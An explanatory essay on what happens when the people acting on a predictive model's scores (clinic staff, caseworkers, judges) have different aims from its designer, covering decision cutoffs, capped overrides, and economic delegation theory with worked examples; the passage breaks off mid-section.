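# When the person who acts on a model's output has different aims from its designer

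## The designer, the second decision maker and the output they share

Many organisations use predictive models to inform decisions that someone else makes. A judge receives a score for the chance that a defendant will miss a court date, a caseworker receives a forecast of how soon a jobseeker will find work, and a bank clerk receives the probability that a payment is fraudulent. Whoever commissioned the model had certain aims, but the judge, the caseworker and the clerk have their own, and they often know things about the case that are not in the model's data. What happens to the defendant or the jobseeker depends on both the model's designer and the person using its output, and it can reflect priorities that the designer never chose.

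Missed medical appointments are an everyday case. Epic, an American software company that supplies hospitals with an electronic record system, has a model that estimates the probability that a patient will not turn up. Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025) report in *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* that more than 142 health care organisations use this model. They tested it on 92,457 patients of community clinics in north Texas, where about 23% of the appointments were no-shows. The score was weak. Given one patient who missed a visit and one who did not, it ranked the pair correctly about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It still had modest value for choosing whom to contact, at some cutoffs between 20% and 30%.

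A clinic can respond to the same no-show probability by phoning the patient or by booking a second patient into the same slot. Flagel (2026), in *Prediction without intervention*, cites a review with three randomised trials of phone calls to high-risk patients, in which the median trial cut missed appointments by about 39%, and warns that overbooking may harm the patient who does arrive. Ardent Health, which runs 30 hospitals, had been phoning patients the day before their visits. In August 2023 it began using Epic's score to pick slots for overbooking, according to MGMA's *Mirror mirror on the wall will the patient show at all*. Scott Mace reported for HealthLeaders that UCSF Health in San Francisco had considered overbooking but decided to use its no-show algorithm only to help patients arrive, with reminders, outreach or a paid ride. Flagel describes another large American health system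 where the response to the score "varies by department".

### The parties and the terms

Ardent's own organisation made the switch, so it did not require anyone there to defy anyone else. Suppose instead that a hospital group's management buys the score so that reception staff will phone patients, but the head of one clinic, who has to answer for idle doctors, uses it to double-book. Management is then the *designer*, the party that sets the objective for a model and its recommendations. A designer may be a legislature, an agency, a firm or a developer. The head of the clinic is the *second decision maker*, the person or body that receives the model's output and chooses the action. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) draw nearly the same distinction in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, between a "strategic" decision maker who selects an algorithm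 to realise social goals and a "practical" one who makes the final choice about each individual. Their running example is a job centre, where many caseworkers in different regions fill the practical role.

The *output* is the score, forecast, recommendation or text that the model produces about a case. For example, in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) study algorithms that narrow many options to a short list from which a person picks. Their examples include content recommendation and a chatbot's answers.

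The *realised policy* is the rule that connects cases to the second decision maker's actions, such as "double-book every slot above 40%", whether or not anyone wrote it down. Its *effective values* are the weights on outcomes that would have made that policy the best choice. These weights describe decisions rather than motives, so if a dozen receptionists each follow their own habits, the weights that best fit their combined decisions may not match any one receptionist's priorities.

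An *override* is a decision that departs from the model's recommendation, and *discretion* is the freedom to override, which may be unlimited or capped. A *transfer of control* gives the second decision maker, instead of the designer, the final say in cases where they disagree. The definition covers only disagreements because it makes no difference who decides when, for example, both would phone the patient. When they disagree, unlimited discretion leaves the designer able only to influence the decision. Tschiatschek and colleagues observe that an unconstrained practical decision maker can adopt any policy, so the strategic decision maker has no control over the resulting values.

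### What a model adds to the principal–agent problem

Economists call the general difficulty the principal–agent problem. In *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973), Ross described an agent who acts on behalf of a principal, chooses the act that best serves the agent, and responds to a fee that the principal can adjust. The principal might prefer to order a particular act, but has trouble monitoring which act the agent chose. Ross also noted that principals sometimes use an agent precisely because the agent has better information. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Jensen and Meckling defined agency as a contract that delegates some decision-making authority, and they identified three costs: the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on guarantees of good conduct, and the "residual loss" to the principal from decisions that still diverge from the principal's interests.

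When the designer and the second decision maker share a model's output, the designer's influence comes to depend mainly on information. A legislature does not normally dock a judge's pay for ignoring a risk score, and a software company does not employ the receptionists who read its forecasts. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) accordingly treats the algorithm as an adviser that can affect the final decision only through its recommendations. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) also lets the designer choose whether to pass the decision to the agent at all.

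The output is also useful for purposes the designer does not share. A clinic head who wants every slot filled will double-book more accurately with the score, so a better model can make the second decision maker more effective at something the designer opposes.

Unlike Ross's principal, who cannot easily see the agent's act, a designer can often log both the probability on the screen and the action that followed for every case. The log lacks the second decision maker's *private information*, the facts about a case that this person knows but that are missing from the model's data.

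### The cutoff rule

*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) splits an algorithm into a prediction and a rule for acting on it. The paper shows that a planner who controls both would train the same predictive component however much she cared about equality between groups. Her preferences affect only the rule that turns predictions into decisions. If that is right, a designer who supplies the prediction and leaves the rule to someone else has given up the component where her preferences matter.

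For a yes-or-no decision the rule is short enough to derive in full. Someone either acts (phones the patient, inspects the restaurant, detains the defendant) or holds back, and the event in question would either happen or not. Acting when it would not have happened is a false alarm, at cost *a*. Holding back when it does happen is a missed case, at cost *m*. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the event has probability *p*, acting costs *a*(1 − *p*) on average and holding back costs *mp*. Acting is therefore cheaper when

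*a*(1 − *p*) < *mp*, which rearranges to *p* > *a*/(*a* + *m*).

The *cutoff*, *a*/(*a* + *m*), is the probability above which the decision maker acts. It is 0.5 when the two costs are equal and lower when missing a case costs more than acting needlessly. The usual reference for the rule is *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which also allows correct decisions to carry costs. In that general form, *a* is how much more acting costs than holding back when the event would not happen, and *m* is how much more holding back costs than acting when it would. The costs can be money, wasted time or the severity of an illness.

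Elkan points out that doubling every cost leaves the cutoff unchanged. For decisions, a table of costs therefore reduces to one number, the ratio of *m* to *a*. We can learn from someone's decisions how they trade missed cases against false alarms, but not how much they care about either.

Changing the ratio between the penalties for a false alarm and a missed case can move the cutoff a long way, even if the model stays the same. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate kidneys from deceased donors, sets the penalty for a false alarm at 1 and varies the penalty for a missed case from 0.1 to 9. As the second penalty rises, the cutoff falls from about 0.91 to 0.10.

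One person may also apply several cutoffs and still be consistent. Elkan gives the example of a bank that must approve or refuse card payments. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys a customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15%, and a $1,000 payment once it passes about 4%. An observer who saw the probabilities and refusals but not the payment amounts would think the bank was inconsistent.

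The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. Agovi and colleagues found that Epic's score overstated the risk of high-risk patients and understated the risk of low-risk ones, so a receptionist who applies a cutoff to that score is relying on an inaccurate estimate of the patient's chance of missing the visit.

### One thousand people

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 people into three groups and its probabilities are accurate. One group has 500 people with a 10% risk of the event, so 50 of them will experience it. Another has 300 people with a 30% risk, which makes 90 cases, and the third has 200 people with a 60% risk, which makes 120.

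The designer considers a missed case as bad as four false alarms, so the designer's cutoff is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Some people do weigh errors this way. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer but not below it, which means he regards a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. The second decision maker counts the two errors equally, so their cutoff is 0.5. The *disagreement interval* is the range of probabilities between the two cutoffs, where the parties prefer different actions. Here it runs from 0.2 to 0.5 and includes the 300 people at 30%.

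| Policy | Missed cases | False alarms | Loss if a missed case counts as 4 | Loss if a missed case counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on nobody | 260 | 0 | 1,040 | 260 |
| Act on the 60% group (second decision maker) | 140 | 80 | 640 | 220 |
| Act on the 30% and 60% groups (designer) | 50 | 290 | 490 | 340 |
| Act on everybody | 0 | 740 | 740 | 740 |

The designer would act on 500 people. That policy misses the 50 cases in the low-risk group and raises 210 + 80 = 290 false alarms, for a loss of 4 × 50 + 290 = 490. The second decision maker acts on 200 people, misses 50 + 90 = 140 cases and raises 80 false alarms. On the designer's weights, the loss is 4 × 140 + 80 = 640. The difference of 150 is the residual loss in Jensen and Meckling's sense, and all of it comes from the 300 people at 30%. Neither of them has misread the score or miscalculated. On equal weights, the second decision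 maker's policy has the lower loss, 220 against 340.

The designer may still be glad to have supplied the model. Without it, both parties would know only the average risk, 26%. A second decision maker with a cutoff of 0.5 would then act on nobody, for a loss of 1,040 under the designer's weights. With the score, the loss falls to 640, even though the second decision maker has different priorities. If the second decision maker knew which of the 300 people were in danger, leaving the choice to that decision maker might reduce the loss further.

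An outsider who sees the decisions but doesn't know anyone's values can only narrow down how the second decision maker weighs missed cases against false alarms. A cutoff of *p* amounts to counting one missed case as (1 − *p*)/*p* false alarms, a conversion that *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* states for a decision about heart patients. The second decision maker acted at 60%, so they must count a missed case as at least 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, false alarms. They did not act at 30%, so they can count it as at most 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Any weight in between produces the same 1,000 decisions, so the outsider can't tell whether they regard a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm or equally bad.

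The designer's policy is no more precise, since it fits any weight from 2.33 to 9. The width of the range depends on where the scores fall. If the model had also produced a group at 45% and the second decision maker had held back there, the upper limit on the second decision maker's weight would drop from 2.33 to about 1.22. Effective values therefore come as a range even in this simple setting. Estimating them from real decisions is harder still, because private information makes the record harder to interpret.

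### Four sources of mismatch

The hospital tells its clerks to phone every patient whose predicted risk of missing a visit is above 20%. A clerk sees 30% beside a name and does not phone. The clerk may think preventing a missed visit is not worth so many calls. The patient may have stopped by yesterday and promised to come. The clinic may have given up phoning and double-booked the slot. Or the clerk may believe the hospital wants the telephone lines kept free. The log records the same override in each case, but the right remedy, if any, depends on the reason.

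The two parties in the 1,000-person example accept the same probability and differ only in the *weights* they give the errors. Such differences can be quite ordinary. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that different patients and clinicians can have different thresholds for the same treatment. *Decision-aid or Controller?* gives more troubling examples: a loan manager whose bias against certain groups conflicts with the firm's interest in profit, and a hiring manager who disregards the firm's affirmative action mandates.

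People who agree on how bad each kind of error is can still act differently if they have *different information*. For example, a caseworker and the designer might both use a cutoff of 20%. The model puts someone's risk at 30%, but the caseworker knows a fact that lowers it to 10%, and rightly holds back. The designer would have done the same with that fact. Private information can also introduce bias. Tschiatschek and colleagues count anything the algorithm is not allowed to process, such as race or gender, as private information, and point out that a decision maker may use it deliberately or through unconscious bias. Two people can also reach different probabilities from the same evidence if they start from different beliefs about the world. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) suggests extending its model to a decision maker who has different beliefs as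 well as a different loss function.

A *different purpose for the output* changes the values of *a* and *m* because the action is different. A needless reminder call takes a few minutes of a clerk's time, while a needless double booking puts two patients into one short slot with "an overworked and rushed provider", as Sara Murray of UCSF Health put it in Mace's report, and much of the harm falls on patients who did nothing wrong. In a randomised study that Flagel lists, schedulers phoned patients at a predicted risk of 15% or more, which implies that one missed visit is as bad as between five and six needless calls. The same cutoff could be far too low for double-booking. Management and the head of the clinic might agree on how harmful missed visits and rushed consultations are and still want different actions at a predicted risk of 30%.

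The parties can also disagree about which outcome the model should predict. Rambachan and colleagues assume a consensus on this but admit that it is often missing. They cite a health care tool that produced large racial disparities because its developers had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care, which matters to the provider, instead of the patient's health. A second decision maker who reads such a score as a measure of sickness will misdirect care even if their values are ordinary.

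The last problem is *misunderstanding of the designer's aims*, where the second decision maker is willing to serve the designer but does not know how. Tschiatschek and colleagues imagine a caseworker who can predict perfectly whether training would get each jobseeker a job. If the agency only wants as many people in work as possible, a threshold on the chance of employment is enough. But the agency may also want to encourage certain groups to improve their qualifications, and then a simple threshold may not be enough, even with perfect predictions. The problem gets worse when caseworkers in different offices serve different populations. A goal such as narrowing the gap between two groups depends on the combined decisions of all the offices, so the agency can still miss it through lack of coordination even if each caseworker follows the stated aim faithfully.

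## How much control a limited right to override transfers

A designer worried about overrides can cap them, for example by requiring caseworkers to follow the model's recommendation in at least 95 cases out of 100. Tschiatschek and colleagues, computer scientists and philosophers at the University of Vienna, studied how much control the designer keeps under such a cap. Their work appeared as a preprint in May 2024 and as a workshop poster that July. They had job centres in mind, including Austria's, but their model fits any organisation where one party selects an algorithm and another makes the final decisions.

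### The Vienna model

The algorithm in this model has only some of the facts about each person, such as age and previous employment. It uses them to predict, for instance, the chance of finding work within three months, and to recommend a treatment, such as a training course. The second decision maker sees both, may know other facts about the person, and chooses the treatment.

The designer acts only once, by choosing an algorithm *A* from those available. The best choice is the one with the highest value of

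*F*(*A*) = *g*(*A*) + *w*₁*ρ*₁(*A*) + *w*₂*ρ*₂(*A*) + …

Here *g* is the main objective, such as the number of people in work. Each *ρ* is a statistic about society, such as the change in women's unemployment, and each *w* is the weight the designer gives it. Suppose an agency would give up 20 jobs to narrow the employment gap between two groups by one percentage point, so the gap has a weight of −20. An algorithm that gets 1,000 people into work with a 10-point gap scores 800. Another that gets 950 into work with a 5-point gap scores 850, so the agency should prefer it.

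This objective can express aims that a single cutoff can't. A gap between groups depends on how everyone is treated, so whether the agency should train one more woman may depend on how many women are already in training. Tschiatschek and colleagues concede that real designers may never write down such a formula, partly because values are hard to put into words.

Their Observation 1 is that the designer has no control over the realised values when second decision makers are unconstrained. This means the designer can't guarantee those values but may still do well, as the designer in the 1,000-person example did by supplying the score.

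### What a 5% allowance can change

Observation 2 shows that a designer who ignores overrides may pick the wrong algorithm by the designer's own standard, even when the second decision maker is allowed to change only a small fraction of the recommendations. The proof is an example, which is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose the designer cares only about accuracy, and one algorithm is right in 82% of cases and a rival in 80%. Caseworkers may change 5% of the recommendations, and they can spot the rival's mistakes but not the first algorithm's.

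Out of 1,000 jobseekers, the first algorithm gets 820 right, and the caseworkers can't improve on that. The second gets 800 right, and the caseworkers correct another 50, for a total of 850. A designer who compares the algorithms without the caseworkers' corrections will choose the first and end up with 30 fewer correct decisions.

This could happen if the rival's mistakes came from facts that a caseworker learns in conversation, such as a pending job offer, while nobody could have foreseen the first algorithm's mistakes. The rival is better only if caseworkers add over 20 more correct decisions to it than to the first algorithm. If they could fix 50 mistakes in either, the first algorithm would reach 870 correct decisions and the rival 850, so the designer's original choice would be right.

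In the proof of Observation 2, the objective contains no social statistics, and the caseworkers use their overrides to do exactly what the designer wants. The proof therefore doesn't involve any transfer of control to someone with other aims, though the observation does give designers a reason to predict overrides before choosing an algorithm.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, found that failing to account for overrides can do much more harm when one decision leads to another. Their decision maker follows the algorithm some of the time and otherwise falls back on an old routine. For example, an algorithm might recommend that a doctor use a new treatment that needs an unfamiliar follow-up. Her patients do reasonably well if she ignores the algorithm throughout, and slightly better if she always follows it. But they could do worse than in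 either case if she starts the new treatment and then returns to her old routine at the follow-up.

In one version of their example, the old routine is worth 0.50 and the algorithm's plan is worth 0.55. Their formula gives a value of 0.455 when the doctor follows 90% of the recommendations, which is worse than having no algorithm. She has to follow more than 95% of them before the algorithm helps. They prove that for any rate of partial compliance, the shortfall can be arbitrarily large. Overrides can also help. If the habitual follow-up suits the new treatment, a doctor who follows half the recommendations gets 0.775, which beats both plans.

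The 1,000-person example gives a rough estimate of how much a cap on overrides matters when the two parties have different values. Suppose the default is now the designer's policy of acting on everyone at 30% or 60% risk, and the second decision maker, who counts both errors equally, may override it a limited number of times. The two disagree only about the 300 people at 30% risk, so the second decision maker will use the overrides on them. Under the designer's weights, the expected loss for each of these people is 0.7 from acting and 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 from holding back, so each override adds 0.5 to the designer's expected loss.

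| Overrides allowed | Designer's loss if the second decision maker follows their own weights | Designer's loss if the overrides do as much damage as possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 490 | 490 |
| 10 (1% of cases) | 495 | 510 |
| 50 (5%) | 515 | 590 |
| 300 (30%) | 640 | 940 |
| No limit | 640 | 1,290 |

A 5% cap transfers control of 50 of the 300 disputed cases, or one in six. A 30% cap transfers all of them, so it protects the designer no better than unlimited discretion unless the second decision maker wants to cause damage. How much control a cap transfers depends on its size relative to the number of people in the disagreement interval. If only 50 people had been in dispute, a 5% cap would have transferred control of every disputed case.

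A cap this low would be a drastic change in some workplaces. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha in which merchants at a car parts retailer overrode a decision tool 71% of the time, and profitability fell by 5.8%. But the overrides raised profits on products in their growth stage, where the tool had little sales history to learn from. A strict cap could also have prevented some of those useful overrides. The table above omits this benefit because it assumes that the second decision maker has no private information.

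### Choosing an algorithm for the worst case

A designer will rarely know in advance how people will use their overrides. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest one cautious approach. For each algorithm, the designer considers every policy that the second decision maker could produce within the limits and finds the one with the lowest *F*. The designer then chooses the algorithm for which this lowest value is highest:

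choose *A* to maximise the minimum of *F*(*π*) over all policies *π* in Π(*A*),

where Π(*A*) is the set of policies that the second decision maker can bring about when the designer has chosen *A*.

This rule doesn't solve the problem in their own proof. Suppose the caseworkers could spoil any 50 correct decisions. The first algorithm would drop from 820 correct decisions to 770, and its rival from 800 to 750. The cautious designer would still pick the first algorithm, as the careless designer did, and would again lose 30 correct decisions if the caseworkers turned out to be the helpful ones in the proof. When accuracy is the only objective and the cap is the same for every algorithm, the worst case lowers every algorithm's score by the same amount, so it can't change their ranking.

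The rule can change which algorithm the designer picks when some algorithms leave less room for overrides than others. Suppose caseworkers can change only 1% of the rival's recommendations. The rival's worst case is then 790 correct decisions per 1,000, against 770 for the first algorithm, so the cautious designer switches to the rival. If the caseworkers then accept every recommendation, the designer has given up 20 correct decisions per 1,000 for protection that wasn't needed. When the second decision maker has unlimited discretion, the rule doesn't help the designer choose, because the worst policy that could result is the same for every algorithm.

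The rule is also based on the worst case, in which the second decision maker deliberately works against the designer. In the 1,000-person example, 50 overrides add 100 to the designer's loss in that case, but only 25 if the second decision maker follows their own priorities. Most caseworkers with different priorities are not trying to sabotage the designer, and a designer who plans for sabotage may deny them discretion that would have let them act on useful private information.

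Even finding the worst case can be difficult. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet considered a decision maker who follows the algorithm in only a limited number of situations. They proved that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can approximate the worst result beyond a certain precision. Other versions of their model are much easier to solve. If the designer knows the person's old routine and the lowest rate at which they will follow advice, the recommendations that perform best in the worst case are the same as for someone who always follows advice at that rate. This works because the person can only fall back on a known routine, whereas the Vienna model allows any policy within the cap.

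A designer could instead estimate how people behave. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) describes an algorithm that learns how often a person follows its recommendations and adjusts them accordingly. The method assumes the person and the algorithm share an objective, so it doesn't cover someone who overrides because they want a different result.

### Simulated overrides on housing data

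Tschiatschek and colleagues also ran simulations, without human participants, to see how far a few overrides could shift the designer's values. They trained a model on 506 Boston-area housing records, each with 13 features, to predict whether the typical home value in a record was above or below the median. They chose these data because other researchers can easily get them and most public employment datasets have no information about individuals.

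The model was a logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. It included penalties for two sensitive features, racial composition and property tax rate. For example, the tax rate penalty rises with the difference between the average tax rate in areas the model classifies as high-value and the average in all areas. The designer's intended weights on the two penalties were 0.5 and 0.25.

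A second classifier with different weights represented the second decision maker. The team looked for weights that would have changed at most 1% of the designer's decisions, or about five records. A wide range of weights met this test. The team concluded that someone who could change 1% of the decisions would determine which values the system realised, and that some control had passed from the designer to that person.

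If many different weights lead to nearly the same decisions, the decisions are weak evidence about the weights. Several works discuss this difficulty. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a model "unidentifiable" when different parameters produce the same behaviour. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) proves a related result for linear problems: a range of costs can make the same decision optimal, and seeing that decision repeatedly doesn't narrow the range.

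The same thing happened with the 1,000 people, where the second decision maker's weight on a missed case could more than triple without changing anyone's treatment. In the housing simulation, up to five decisions changed, so some control may have transferred. But we can't infer how much from the range of weights that fit, because that range could be wide even if no decisions had changed.

A better measure of the control transferred is how far the designer's own statistics moved. The property tax rate averages about 408 in these data, and at least a quarter of the records have a rate of 666 or more, according to the summary in *Solution Data Exploration*. If the penalty uses the dataset's original units, moving five of those high-tax records into the high-value class could shift the tax penalty by about 2.5. That penalty was between 3.4 and 3.9 in the team's later experiment, so five decisions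 could matter. The team suspected that a small allowance could undo much of a designer's work when the designer has already reduced a gap to nearly zero. That may be right, but they would need to report the change in the penalties to show it.

Their next experiment comes closer to this. They took the designer's recommendations, corrected a growing number of them at random to match the true home values, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. The more decisions they corrected, the worse the designer's fairness statistics became. They attribute this to bias in the data. The true values are related to race and tax rates, and the designer had accepted some errors to weaken that relationship in the model's decisions, so a well-meaning expert who fixes those errors brings the relationship back.

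This is a more persuasive example of an override working against the designer's values, because it doesn't require anyone to infer weights from decisions. The expert isn't prejudiced or careless either, and may not know why the algorithm made the errors. The size of the effect is harder to judge, because the team rescaled the statistics to run from 0 to 1 and the results varied a lot between runs with the same number of corrections. Real experts also don't choose cases at random or always know the right answer.

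### Several decision makers and one goal

Caseworkers who share the designer's aims can still miss a population-wide goal when each office sees only its own part of the population. *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Hamman and Dutta, 2023) gives an extreme example with two lenders. One has 90% women applicants and rejects everyone, while the other has 90% men and approves everyone. Each lender treats its own men and women identically, but if both have the same number of applicants, 90% of all the men get a loan and only 10% of the women do.

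The arithmetic comes from work on federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, but it also applies to job centres. Suppose a northern centre has 90 men and 10 women, and a southern centre has 10 men and 90 women. The northern centre has enough places to train 60% of its jobseekers, and the southern centre has enough for 20%. If each centre offers places to men and women at equal rates, 56 of the 100 men get training, but only 24 of the 100 women do.

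This gap doesn't show in either centre's own records, and the caseworkers couldn't close it even if they knew about it. If the northern centre trained all 10 of its women and the southern centre gave all 20 of its places to women, men would still get 50 of the 80 places, all of them in the north. Closing the gap completely requires moving places from north to south, which is a decision for the agency.

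Hamman and Dutta prove that equal treatment within each office guarantees equal treatment overall if every office has the same mix of groups. That condition is sufficient but not necessary. Equal treatment overall doesn't guarantee equal treatment within each office. If one lending office approved only men and another of the same size and mix approved only women, the overall approval rates would match, and an agency that checked only the national figures would miss the discrimination in both offices. *GLOCALFAIR* (2024) proposes a training method that tries to reduce both overall and within-office gaps, since fixing one may not fix the other.

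Tschiatschek and colleagues made the same general argument and tested it on the housing data. They divided the records into two subpopulations and compared three strategies on data not used in training. The first applied the designer's optimum to the whole population. In the second, local decision makers corrected some decisions to match the true values. In the third, each local decision maker pursued the designer's full objective, but only for their own subpopulation. Lower penalties are better, and the ± figures are standard errors.

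| Strategy | Penalty for racial composition | Penalty for tax rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimise for everyone together | 6.65 ± 0.58 | 3.40 ± 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Correct decisions locally | 7.99 ± 0.56 | 3.56 ± 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Optimise for each subpopulation | 5.94 ± 0.53 | 3.88 ± 0.29 | 0.48 |

The first and last rows show whether coordination helped. Local optimisation did worse on the tax rate, by 0.48, but better on racial composition, by 0.71, and it was slightly more accurate. If the estimates are independent, the standard errors of those two differences are about 0.38 and 0.79, so both differences could easily be due to chance. If the tax penalty is in the original units and the model classifies half the areas as high-value, the tax difference amounts to only about one dollar in the average tax rate of those areas.

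Local corrections raised the penalty for racial composition by 1.34 compared with the first row. The difference is about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive at best. Comparing the strategies on the same random splits of the data might give a more precise answer, but the separate standard errors aren't enough to make that comparison.

The accuracies are a bigger problem. The team split home values at the median, so guessing would be right about half the time. The strategy that was supposed to offer the best trade-off was right 45% of the time, and the most accurate one was right 55% of the time. The team held back a fifth of the data for testing, or about 101 records, and on a single test set of that size, guessing would often score anywhere between 40% and 60%. No designer would deploy a model this inaccurate, so we can't learn much from it about how overrides affect the balance between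 accuracy and fairness in a model that works.

The data are also flawed. Fairlearn's *Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset* explains that the column the team describes as the proportion of Black residents is actually 1000(*B* − 0.63)², where *B* is that proportion. A town where 26% of residents are Black gets the same value, about 137, as a town where all residents are Black. Scikit-learn's *sklearn.datasets.load boston* calls the variable "non-invertible", and the maintainers of this popular machine-learning library strongly discourage using the dataset except for teaching and research about such problems.

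This affects the simulation directly because the team created its two subpopulations by splitting this column at 50. Under the column's formula, values below 50 represent towns that are about 41% to 85% Black, so a town that is 90% Black falls in the same subpopulation as one with no Black residents. The subpopulations are also very uneven in size, with fewer than a quarter of the records below the split. The team expected other model choices to lead to similar insights, but a different model would not fix the problems in the data. The lenders and job centres provide a much clearer reason to coordinate than these results.

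## When theory favours leaving the decision to someone with other aims

A cap on overrides limits how far a second decision maker can pursue other aims, but it also limits how much they can use their private information. Economists have studied this trade-off since the late 1970s as the delegation problem. They ask how much freedom a principal should give an agent who knows more but has different aims, when the principal can't use pay to align their interests.

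### Setting limits in advance

Bengt Holmström set out the standard model in his 1978 doctoral thesis. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, a reading list by Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), summarises it. The principal announces a set of permitted actions. The agent then observes the circumstances, which the principal can't see, and picks an action from the set. Holmström found conditions under which the best set is a single unbroken range, and showed that the agent should have more discretion the closer its preferences are to the principal's.

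Suppose an agency must decide how many hours of training each jobseeker gets. The number that best serves the agency's aims is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the caseworker can tell what it is. The caseworker always wants to give 10 hours more. The agency's loss is the square of the error, so an error of 20 hours is four times as bad as an error of 10.

If the agency sets the hours itself, its best choice is 50 for everyone, with an average loss of about 833. A caseworker with complete freedom gives everyone 10 hours too many, for a loss of 100. The agency does slightly better by letting the caseworker choose any number up to 90. This cap affects only the jobseekers who need more than 80 hours. They all get 90, which is their average need, and the overall average loss falls to about 87.

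The agency could also ask the caseworker for the right number and then set the hours itself. But a caseworker who wants extra hours will exaggerate, the agency will discount the answer, and exact figures will no longer be informative. At most two messages remain believable here, "under 30 hours" and "over 30 hours", and the agency's best responses are 15 and 65 hours. A caseworker whose jobseeker needs exactly 30 hours would like to give 40, which is 25 away from either response, so the caseworker gains nothing by lying. The loss is about 308.

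| Who sets the hours | Loss if the caseworker wants 10 extra hours | Loss if the caseworker wants 30 extra hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agency, without asking | 833 | 833 |
| Agency, after asking | 308 | 833 |
| Caseworker, with complete freedom | 100 | 900 |
| Caseworker, up to the best cap (90 or 70 hours) | 87 | 540 |

A caseworker who wants 30 extra hours can't say anything the agency would believe, and letting the caseworker choose the hours freely is worse for the agency than a fixed 50 hours. Letting the caseworker choose any number up to 70 is still better for the agency than either.

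In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) found that a principal does better by handing control to a better-informed agent than by asking for the information, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Keeping a right of veto usually leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. A cap can help where a veto does not because the agency sets the cap beforehand but decides on a veto after seeing the proposal. An agent who expects that reaction has a reason to distort the proposal, which hides information.

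Dessein assumes that the agent is perfectly informed. *Informational control and organizational design* considers a principal who can limit how precise the agent's information is, without learning its content. When the principal's and agent's preferences are fairly close, this reverses Dessein's ranking, and the principal does better to ask the agent for advice and make the decision herself than to delegate it.

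*Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) works out the best permitted set for a much wider class of cases, including agents whose bias changes with the circumstances. For instance, a caseworker might be too generous to people in great need and too strict with everyone else. The paper finds that a single range is still best when preferences are close enough. Like Holmström, it assumes that the principal can commit to the set and can't attach payments to the agent's choices. The result also depends on treating circumstances as continuous. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) shows that the best sets have a different structure when only a finite number of situations can arise, though they approach Holmström's as that number grows.

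### The right to decide and actual control

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate's proposal. But a boss who knows little about the options will usually approve it, for fear of picking something worse, and the subordinate then has real authority. Overwork and urgency also increase the subordinate's real authority, because they leave the boss less time to learn about the options.

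Either the designer of a predictive model or the person who uses it can hold real authority over a decision. A judge has the formal authority to detain or release a defendant, but if the judge has three minutes for each case and follows every recommendation, the model's designer has most of the real authority. A judge who knows the defendants well and uses the score selectively has both formal and real authority.

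In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal and the agent each put effort into finding out which project is best. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. The principal's own favourite project is worth *B* to her, and the agent's favourite is worth a fraction *α* of that. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* if she keeps formal authority, and

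*eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB* if she gives it to the agent.

Delegation gives the agent's preferences priority, but it also raises *e*, because the agent no longer has to fear that the principal will overrule a well-researched choice. Say that *B* is 100 and *α* is 0.9, while the principal's favourite project gives the agent only 30% of what the agent's own favourite would. Suppose also that the agent's cost of effort rises with the square of *e*, at a rate that would lead the agent to become informed for certain if the principal never learned anything. Even an agent with the final say makes a little less effort when the principal is likely to be informed, because the principal can then suggest a project if the agent finds nothing. The trade looks like this:

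| Principal's chance of knowing the best project | Agent's chance if the principal keeps authority | Agent's chance under delegation | Principal's payoff if she keeps authority | Principal's payoff under delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 91% | 74 | 85 |
| 95% | 5% | 72% | 95 | 91 |

Aghion and Tirole conclude that a principal who is already very well informed should keep the decision, since the agent's initiative then adds little. An accurate predictive model could make a designer that well informed. But the model would also discourage the agent from learning anything independently, so if it later became less accurate, the designer might find that nobody else had stayed informed.

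They also found that an agent may withhold information from the principal when their preferences are far apart, because a better-informed principal will overrule more proposals. An agent with the final say can't be overruled, so it doesn't have this reason to withhold information. The basic model assumes that the agent doesn't respond to bonuses, that nobody can describe the projects in a contract beforehand, and that an uninformed principal would rather accept the agent's proposal than do nothing.

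### A public prediction and a private signal

When a decision is yes or no, the designer can't cap the second decision maker's choice within a single case, and must either let that person choose or decide alone. Ruqing Xu, an economist at Cornell, modelled this choice in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*.

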